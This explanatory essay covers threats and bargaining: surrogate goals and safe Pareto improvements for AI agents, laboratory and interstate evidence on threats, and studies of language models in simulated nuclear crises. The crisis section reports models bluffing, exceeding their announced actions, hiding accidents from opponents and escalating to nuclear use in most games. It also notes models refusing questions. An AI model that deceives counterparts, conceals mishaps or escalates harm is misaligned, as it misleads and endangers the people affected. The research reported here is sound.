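A target that can neither prevent threats nor agree on what counts as one might still make them less dangerous by adopting a *surrogate goal*. This is an added goal that is meant to draw threats away from what the target cares about, and that does the target no harm if frustrated. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it the following year, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list of research from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems.

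Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has made his agent as averse to Alice burning $100 of her own money as it is to the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, she is $100 poorer, as she would be if she had bought the advertisements, but Bob has lost nothing.

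In the worked example, the agent and its owner would see the outcomes differently.

| What happens | Payoff that guides the agent | Owner's real payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent complies | −30 | −30 | +30 |
| The agent refuses and the threatener executes the surrogate threat | −100 | 0 | −20 |
| The agent refuses and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A surrogate goal could reduce targets' losses in the bluffing equilibrium described earlier. Out of 1,200 encounters, 100 ended in compliance and 90 in execution, so targets lost 10 on average. Suppose the willing threateners gain by letting others see them keep their word, and that burning money would do this just as well. With a surrogate goal, agents and threateners would behave as before and threateners would gain just as much, but the 90 executions would be harmless, so the average loss would fall to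 2.5.

### Why the two threats must match

Alice will use the surrogate threat only if it works at least as well for her as the real one. If the agent counted the burning of money as a loss of 50 instead of 100, its critical risk for that threat would be 0.6. A threatener that is 40 per cent likely to punish would then fail if it threatened to burn money but succeed if it threatened the owner, so it would keep threatening the owner. The same problem arises if the surrogate threat costs the threatener more than the real one.

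The owner also suffers if the surrogate threat costs the threatener much less than the real one, because the agent would then give in more often. Suppose a threatener would gain 10 in reputation by carrying out either threat. It would not carry out the real threat at a cost of 20, but it would carry out the surrogate threat at a cost of 1, so only the surrogate threat would be credible.

If the surrogate threat exactly matches the real one, the threatener has no reason to prefer either. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the surrogate threat slightly easier to carry out, while keeping the agent just as likely to give in to it. An owner could instead make the agent a little less willing to give in to real threats, but Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this changes how the agent treats a threatener that doesn't know about the surrogate goal. In any case, the threatener has to believe that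 the agent really cares about the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalize this in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). A *Pareto improvement* makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* one does so no matter how the agents would otherwise have bargained, so their owners can accept it without predicting who would win or agreeing on what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other agents do, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, owners can replace a dangerous game with a harmless one that has the same structure.

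DiGiovanni gives the example of AI systems that settle a dispute by simulating a war and honouring the result. He also mentions possible historical precedents, including single combat.

### Objections to surrogate goals

Surrogate goals do not prevent extortion, since an agent with one still pays 30 whenever it would have paid before. They also don't help against a threatener that wants to hurt the owner, because burning money would not satisfy that threatener.

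The hardest objection is that the owner has an incentive to want his agent to refuse every time. Once the threatener is aiming at the surrogate goal, the owner would lose nothing if the agent refused and 30 if it complied. A threatener that suspects he has arranged for the agent to refuse will go back to threatening him directly. The owner might also choose a tougher agent without meaning to cheat, because conflict now does him little harm.

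DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might reassure the other side. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the other side would not join and conflict would be dangerous, meets the first condition and fails the second. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition the other side would insist on. If it insists on foreknowledge independence, an owner may have to install the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decision, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose.

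The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, and then they have a new bargaining problem. Even if a surrogate goal is better than how its owner would otherwise have bargained, another policy, such as refusing all threats, might be better still.

Some later proposals use programs that read each other. A *renegotiation program* bargains as it otherwise would, but if the talks fail and the other side has such a program too, it proposes a less destructive form of conflict. In DiGiovanni's example, one system demands half of the control over a future AI's values, while another demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation programs, they make the same incompatible demands, but then compete for control without the device. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*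 develops this approach. One reason for doing so is that highly capable AI systems may still be poor bargainers. The results so far assume that each side can verify what the other's program would have done in circumstances that never arose.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had three versions, with a real, a surrogate or a pointless threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. If he refuses, the company will spend a certain sum on spreading rumours about his restaurant in the real version, and burn the same sum in the surrogate version. A pointless threat might be to spend the money on pineapple pizzas.

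In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that produced more varied answers and told the models to ignore pointless threats. They then sampled 20 answers per scenario. A model that gave in to the real threat 12 times out of 20 should give in to the surrogate threat about as often after receiving the surrogate goal.

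They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model gets an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered real ones.
- **Three steps.** One request asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, another asks for a translation into the matching real threat. A final request, in a fresh conversation, asks for a response to the translation.
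- **Three steps with a trained translator.** The method is the same, except that fine-tuning prepares the model for the translation.

The three-step method addresses a version of the owner's temptation. A model that can identify a threat as a surrogate may refuse more often because no harm will come to its user. The method avoids this by giving the model only an ordinary threat in a fresh conversation.

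Fine-tuning matched the responses to real threats most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and prompting did much worse. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method detectably changed how the models responded to real threats. The results for GPT-3.5 with the three-step method are weak evidence because the model refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios could be scored.

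The methods differed more in their side effects. An agent that objects to burning money might try to prevent it even when nobody has made a threat, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios to check for this.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
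| Prompting, with written reasoning | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but prompting did not lower GPT-4's scores. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Overall, the researchers preferred the three-step method.

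The paper appeared in April 2026, but its models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models may follow the instructions much more easily, or may reason more about why a surrogate threat is harmless, so the ranking of the methods could change.

The scenarios were also simple. Each surrogate threat had an obvious real counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. If it could have answered the rumours with an advertising campaign, the researchers would have had to decide what the equivalent response to burning money was. No threatener took part, so the experiment tested whether an agent can be made to care about a surrogate goal, but not whether anyone would believe that it does and choose to threaten that goal instead of its owner.

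## How do people, states and language models respond to threats?

A target that reasons by backward induction ignores a threat if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. The target is trusting the threatener to act in its own interest, and gets hurt if the threatener doesn't. Experimenters have measured how far people trust each other in this way and how often they are right to.

### Relying on someone else's self-interest

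Beard and Beil (1994), in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, tested a game that Rosenthal had proposed in 1981. The first player can take a sure $9.75, which leaves the second player with $3, or she can let him decide the result. He then chooses either $10 for her and $5 for himself, or $3 for her and $4.75 for himself. Choosing the latter would cost him 25 cents and her $7, so by backward induction she should let him choose.

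Of 35 first players, 23 took a sure $9.75 rather than trust the second player to choose the result that was better for both. Trusting could gain them only 25 cents and might lose them $6.75, so it made sense only if the chance of the second player choosing the worse result was below a critical risk of 0.25/7, or just under 4 per cent. Of the 12 second players who got to choose, 2 chose the worse result. At that rate, trusting earned about $8.83 on average, so the 23 were right to be careful.

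In another version, the sure payment was $7. This raised the critical risk to 43 per cent, and only a fifth of first players took the money. In a third version, the sure payment was $9.75 again, but the second player would lose $2 instead of 25 cents by making the harmful choice. Nearly half of the first players still took the sure money, although all 17 second players who got to choose picked the better result. Even this caution is hard to call a mistake, because if 5 per cent of second players were careless or spiteful, 17 in a row would still pick the better result about four times in ten.

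Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn (2011), in *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab?*, asked why second players make the harmful choice. One possible reason is envy, since the first player usually gets twice as much. They had people in Paris play the original game ten times, each time with a new partner, and compared it with a version in which both players got €10 if all went well. Second players made the harmful choice in 19 per cent of decisions in the original game and 27 per cent in the equal one, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so envy doesn't seem to be the reason. Nor were a few unusual people responsible, because more than half of the second players made the harmful choice at least once.

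Carelessness may explain some of it. Only one of the ten rounds counted for payment, so a wrong choice cost the second player at most 2.5 cents on average. The same people might be more careful if more money were at stake.

If one threatener in six would carry out a threat even at a loss to itself, a target with a critical risk of 0.3 can still refuse such a threat, but one with a critical risk of 0.05 can't.

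### When punishment is cheap

The second player in these games has no reason to resent being trusted, because he does better than if the first player had taken the sure money. In a threat, the target's refusal hurts the threatener. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, studied both situations with students at the University of Virginia, who played each game once for money. In the games with a threat, the payoffs were in cents:

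| What happens | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff, expensive punishment | Second player's payoff, cheap punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first player gives in | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| The first player refuses and the second punishes | 60 | 10 | 48 |
| The first player refuses and the second does nothing | 90 | 50 | 50 |

The second player wants the first to give in, but loses money by punishing a refusal. Punishment costs him 40 cents in one version and 2 cents in the other. By backward induction, the first player should refuse in both versions, and the second should do nothing.

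When punishment was expensive, 22 of 25 first players refused, and none were punished. When it was cheap, 8 of 25 gave in and 17 refused, of whom 8 were punished. Reducing the punisher's cost by 38 cents thus led people to carry out the threat almost half the time, when before nobody had.

The next table compares these results with those of the trust games. "Playing safe" means taking the sure money or giving in to the threat.

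| Game | Cost of doing harm | First player's critical risk | First players who played safe | Second players who did harm when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and Beil, original | 25 cents | 4% | 66% | 17% |
| Beard and Beil, lower sure payment | 25 cents | 43% | 20% | 0% |
| Beard and Beil, costlier harm | $2 | 4% | 47% | 0% |
| Goeree and Holt, trust, expensive harm | 60 cents | 14% | 16% | 0% |
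| Goeree and Holt, trust, cheap harm | 2 cents | 14% | 52% | 25% |
| Goeree and Holt, threat, expensive harm | 40 cents | 67% | 12% | 0% |
| Goeree and Holt, threat, cheap harm | 2 cents | 67% | 32% | 47% |

The cost of carrying out a threat clearly matters, and its effect is gradual, which backward induction does not allow for. Harm is common when it costs 2 cents and disappears at 40 cents or more. First players seem to anticipate this.

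The 8 first players who gave in to the cheap threat would have earned more on average by refusing, about 76 cents instead of 70. The risk of the threat being carried out was 47 per cent, well below their critical risk of 67 per cent.

It is also unclear how many of the punishers were retaliating. When harming the first player cost 2 cents, 8 of 17 second players did so in the threat game, and 3 of 12 did so in the trust game, where they had nothing to retaliate for. The difference suggests that some people wanted revenge, but the samples are too small to be sure. No one in these games announced a threat, so the first player had to work out from the payoffs that the second might punish her.

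### Paying to punish

*An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) introduced the *ultimatum game*, which provides much stronger evidence that people will pay for revenge. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other can accept or reject the division, and if they reject it, both get nothing. Someone who cares only about money would accept any positive amount.

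People often reject low offers in ultimatum games, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined the results of 75 such experiments. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders rejected about one offer in six, but they rejected low offers much more often. Le Lec (2019) describes an experiment by Bolton and colleagues in which players instead divided chances of winning a prize, and responders tended to reject very low chances.

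A responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to make the proposer lose 8. The threatener in the worked example would give up 20 to make the target lose 100, which is slightly more harm for each unit given up. So a threatener with the same preferences as an ordinary ultimatum player might well be willing to carry out the threat. If the payoffs include the satisfaction of punishing, the responder's threat to reject a low offer is a warning.

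People will give up only so much money to punish an unfair offer. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in poor villages in north-east India, where the largest sum was more than a year's income. As the sum grew, people rejected the same percentage less often, and at the highest stakes they rejected almost nothing. The target of a threat should therefore be slow to infer that someone who retaliates over a small insult would ruin himself over a large one.

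In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, responders who rejected a low offer were mainly punishing a choice they considered unfair. The offer was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, but the experimenters varied what else the proposer could have offered. When the proposer could have offered an equal split, 44 per cent of responders rejected the offer, compared with only 18 per cent when the proposer had no alternative.

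The ultimatum game is better evidence about how targets behave than about how extortioners do, because extortioners have less cause to feel wronged. The experiments don't show that people will pay much to punish someone who refuses their extortion demand.

### Why refuse a threat that one believes?

The proposer in an ultimatum game also threatens the responder, who must accept the proposed division or leave both players with nothing. The rules enforce this threat, so it is fully credible and p is 1. Some responders still reject low offers. For them, accepting a small share from somebody who could have been fair is worse than getting nothing, so their critical risk is above 1.

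Threateners nearly always have a choice too, so their targets have the same reason for resentment. A threatener can sometimes reduce this resentment by presenting its demand as a rule it applies to everybody, or by letting the target comply without admitting it.

A target may also refuse because it is thinking about later demands. Political scientists have studied this reason most, because powerful states often fail to get their way by threatening weak ones.

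### Threats between states

Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) describes a collection of 210 cases in which one state threatened to use military force unless another changed its behaviour. The collection covers only these compellent threats. Deterrent threats are much harder to count because a successful one leaves nothing to record.

Most of the threateners were considerably stronger than their targets, yet most of the threats failed. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that strength itself may be part of the reason. A strong threatener can easily come back with more demands, while a weak one may have only one chance. If the target gives in now, a strong threatener learns that the target is willing to yield and can use that later. The target therefore has more to lose by complying with a strong state than what is being demanded now.

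Suppose that in the worked example a strong threatener is 50 per cent likely to carry out its threat and, if the target pays, 80 per cent likely to demand another 30 later. Refusing costs the target 50 on average and complying costs 30 + 0.8 × 30 = 54, so the target should refuse. A weak threatener is 40 per cent likely to carry out its threat and 10 per cent likely to make the second demand. Refusing then costs 40 on average and complying costs 33, so the target should pay.

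The strong threatener could solve the problem by asking for less. If the target lost less than 26 by meeting the present demand, the total would be below 50 and the target would comply. But the threatener has to know how much the target worries about the future, and the target has an incentive to exaggerate that worry. Sechser argues that strong states therefore tend to demand more than their targets will accept.

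In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded territory near Leningrad and a naval base at Hanko from Finland, and offered other land in exchange. Finland had no hope of winning a long war alone, but many of its leaders feared that concessions would weaken its defences and lead to further demands. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. In the peace treaty of March 1940, Finland lost more than the Soviet Union had originally asked for. This doesn't settle whether refusing was a mistake, because nobody knows what else Finland would have had to give up if it had agreed.

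Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same collection to study nuclear weapons in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). States with nuclear weapons were no more likely than others to succeed with compellent threats. They expected this, for reasons that match the repaired rule for believing threats. They argue that a threat works better if the threatener could seize what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. A nuclear strike on disputed territory would ruin the territory and turn the rest of the world against the attacker, so the attacker would gain little by carrying out the threat after a refusal, despite the enormous harm it would do.

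### Evidence on assurance

Sechser's argument is about what a target that complies would have to give up later. Complying can also fail to prevent the threatened harm, which lowers the value of giving in, as described at the beginning with p and r.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that researchers have studied the credibility of threats far more than that of the accompanying promise not to punish a target that complies. Strong states may struggle to make this promise believable, because the forces that make their threats believable would also let them attack after the target complies. Building up those forces may therefore raise both p and r. The paper's survey experiment, which used a hypothetical dispute between states, supports the view that coercion depends on believable assurances as well as believable threats.

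Like the experiments on audience costs, this one measures opinions about an imaginary crisis. People who consider a promise when a survey draws attention to it might overlook it under pressure. But a government might give the promise more weight than respondents do, because its own survival is at stake.

Real cases are hard to interpret. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 under American and British pressure. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been tricked into disarming. The original promise may have been sincere, since the intervention came eight years later in response to an uprising. But whether the threatener lied or changed its mind matters little to a target, which has to estimate r over the whole period in which it will be defenceless.

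### Which threats do we get to see?

Most recorded threats fail, but this does not show that threats seldom work, because states choose when to make them and targets sometimes give in before a threat is made. If a small country expects a powerful neighbour to use force, it may drop its claim to an island without being threatened. If nobody would believe a threat, the neighbour may not make one. Recorded threats come mainly from the cases in between, where the threatener thought a threat might succeed and the target hadn't already given way.

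This can make a strong state look less successful than a weak one. Suppose each has 100 disputes.

| | Weak state | Strong state |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that give in before any threat | 10 | 50 |
| Threats made | 60 | 40 |
| Threats that succeed | 30 | 12 |
| Success rate of recorded threats | 50% | 30% |
| Disputes in which the state gets its way | 40 | 62 |

The strong state gets its way much more often, but its easiest targets never appear in the records of threats. The targets that do appear have the most to lose by complying, or the most doubt about whether the strong state would act. Someone who saw only these records would conclude that strength is a disadvantage.

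Selection therefore competes with Sechser's explanation. Both predict that strong states will often fail, so a low success rate isn't enough to choose between them, but evidence about why targets resist could be. If targets of strong states say in private that they fear further demands, this supports Sechser, whereas selection is the better explanation if they say they don't expect an attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection statistically and still found no advantage for nuclear states, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the disputes in which nobody made a threat.

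Small laboratory experiments are valuable despite the trivial sums at stake, partly because the experimenter can decide who faces a threat. The students in Virginia, for example, could not avoid the threat game by settling beforehand.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can also use language models to simulate a crisis that the parties did not choose. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

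In every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the situation, including how credible the opponent was.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, and could add what it would do if the opponent took a certain step.
4. It chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

The 30 possible actions escalated from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only after the turn ended.

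Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent chose a milder action on its next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent), and stayed at the same level or escalated after the other 208.

We can't tell from this figure whether the threats had any effect without knowing how often opponents moved to a milder action when nobody had made a threat. If they did so in 15 per cent of those turns, threats nearly doubled the rate, but if they did so in 35 per cent, threats made de-escalation less likely. The closest comparison in the paper is the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranges from putting weapons on alert to using them. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of these, which is almost the same rate, but many of those actions probably came with threats.

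The figure also mostly reflects GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the threats, while Claude made 34 and Gemini made 10. GPT-5.2 often did less than it had threatened, while Claude usually did as much or more. Yet opponents backed off about equally often, after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. If p determined whether opponents backed off, Claude's threats should have worked much more often than GPT-5.2's.

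### Why giving in was a losing move

The rules of the game may explain why p made so little difference. In each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game. A model that chose a milder action in response to a threat therefore lost ground at once, unless its opponent became milder too. The two sides could not end the game by compromising, so a model that gave in had no protection against the next demand.

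The instructions also discouraged backing down. In one scenario, three allies would reconsider their commitments if the leader appeared weak. In another, the side controlling more territory after 15 turns would win an entire mineral concession. In a third, losing would mean the end of the government and prison or execution for its leaders. In the most extreme scenario, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

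With such stakes, complying can be as bad as the threatened harm or worse, which puts the critical risk close to 1 or above it. The theory then predicts that the target will refuse even if it believes the threat. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest choice was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of their choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they regard every concession as ruinous for their reputation. Several of the scenarios given to the models contained something close to the second explanation.

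It also means de-escalation is a poor measure of compliance. A model that followed a large nuclear strike with a smaller one would count as de-escalating, even if it ignored the threatener's demand. And a model could have met a demand to stay out of one area while escalating in another.

Carrying out a nuclear threat also did less harm to the side that made it than it would in reality. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score counted territory, not deaths. This may partly explain why one or both sides used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

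### How the models judged each other

The models gave each other two credibility ratings, one for whether recent actions matched announcements and one for whether the opponent followed through on its threats and stated aims. Payne calls the second resolve. The table gives the share of ratings in which opponents found each model's resolve highly credible, and each model's record against the other two.

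| Model | Actions that matched the announcement | Resolve highly credible, no deadline | Resolve highly credible, deadline | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 46% | 47% | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 43% | 67% | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 31% | 23% | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In the games without a deadline, opponents rated the resolve of Claude and GPT-5.2 almost equally, yet Claude won all its games and GPT-5.2 lost all of its games. Payne explains that GPT-5.2 made its restraint credible by announcing it and then showing it, so opponents believed it and attacked. A player can keep its word without being likely to punish, and only the likelihood of punishing enters p. A reputation score that counts every kept promise, like the one in the negotiating programs discussed earlier, would fail to separate the two.

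The written assessments were often sharper than the ratings. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 was destroying its own credibility by repeatedly making strong conditional statements and then acting at a lower level. In another, Claude called GPT-5.2 a systematic bluffer.

At low levels of conflict, 84 per cent of Claude's actions matched what it had announced. It went further than announced 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent of the time near the top. Such a threatener is frightening because its target can expect at least what was threatened. But the target can't rely on its announcements of restraint, and so has less to gain by complying. Payne credits Claude with a clever strategy, and Claude did win most of its games, but the same habit might have made a settlement impossible in a game that allowed one.

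GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a game against Gemini that was due to end after 20 turns, its actions were usually no more aggressive than it had announced. On turn 18, it threatened a nuclear attack but chose a conventional one. Citing the gap between what GPT-5.2 said and what it did, Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold again on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes.

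Gemini had extrapolated from GPT-5.2's behavior in earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 still had a chance to recover later. By turn 19, GPT-5.2 was losing and had almost no time left, so carrying out its threat could gain it something that waiting could not. A target that considered what the threatener could still gain would have had reason to worry, no matter how many earlier threats had been empty.

An accident then turned the strikes on turn 19 into an all-out nuclear attack. The simulation included such accidents on purpose. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and this happened in 18 of the 21 games. The accident was visible only to the model whose action was replaced, and no model ever disclosed one to its opponent, although the instructions mentioned that option. Opponents treated the accidents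 as deliberate aggression, so they did not meet the condition for Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, which requires the target to understand that the threatener does not fully control the danger.

Payne concludes from little evidence that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. The conclusion is based on Claude's game against itself, which became nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 and its copy also found each other highly credible, but their game lasted the full 40 turns and neither used a nuclear weapon. Each pairing played only one game, so the contrast is better evidence of differences between the two models than of the effect of credibility.

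### Do other studies of language models agree?

Payne did not have people play the same game, so we can't tell whether the models were unusually stubborn or whether the game would make anyone stubborn. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that Lamparth's team found the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. That wargame had no nuclear options and used an earlier generation of models.

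Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of actions in each. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent.

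So models do recommend restraint when it doesn't automatically lose them the game. This makes it more likely that models in Payne's simulation refused to concede largely because of its rules. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used mostly different models and recommending no escalation is easier than conceding under threat.

The benchmark also shows that such answers are unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A game with dozens of decisions, each depending on the last, could easily end differently if the same models played it again. Payne's 21 games are enough to show what these models can do, but he acknowledges that they are too few to be statistically confident in all of the findings.

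Whether a model recommends carrying out a threat can depend on the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a contest over resources. The country had already armed its nuclear weapons, and its opponent had none. A launch would win the contest with no risk of retaliation. When the country was going to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. When the contest was evenly balanced, it did so in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese runs.

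Touchent then varied the language of the question and the language the model was told to reason in. When the question was in English, the model recommended a launch 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English, and 37 per cent of the time if told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral harm or the millions of victims, which the question had left out. Five of the nine models showed no such effect, mostly because they recommended a launch nearly every time in any language.

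GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, and its apparent willingness to use nuclear weapons varied widely. It seldom used them in Payne's open-ended games but always did in the games with a deadline. In Touchent's study, it recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs under every condition. In the benchmark, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in less than a quarter of its answers. The low cost of carrying out a threat and the lack of a next round explain some of this variation, since game theory predicts that a threatener's behaviour will depend on its costs. Neither explains the effect of language, because the payoffs were the same in English and Japanese.

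Payne's study was the only one in which the target of a threat could reply. Touchent's opponent was defenceless and had no decision to make, and the benchmark consisted of single questions with no opponent. All three models in Payne's simulation have since been replaced by newer ones, which may respond differently. Repeating the simulation with newer models would be more informative if it also removed the threats from some games at random, let the two sides negotiate a settlement, and had people play under the same rules.
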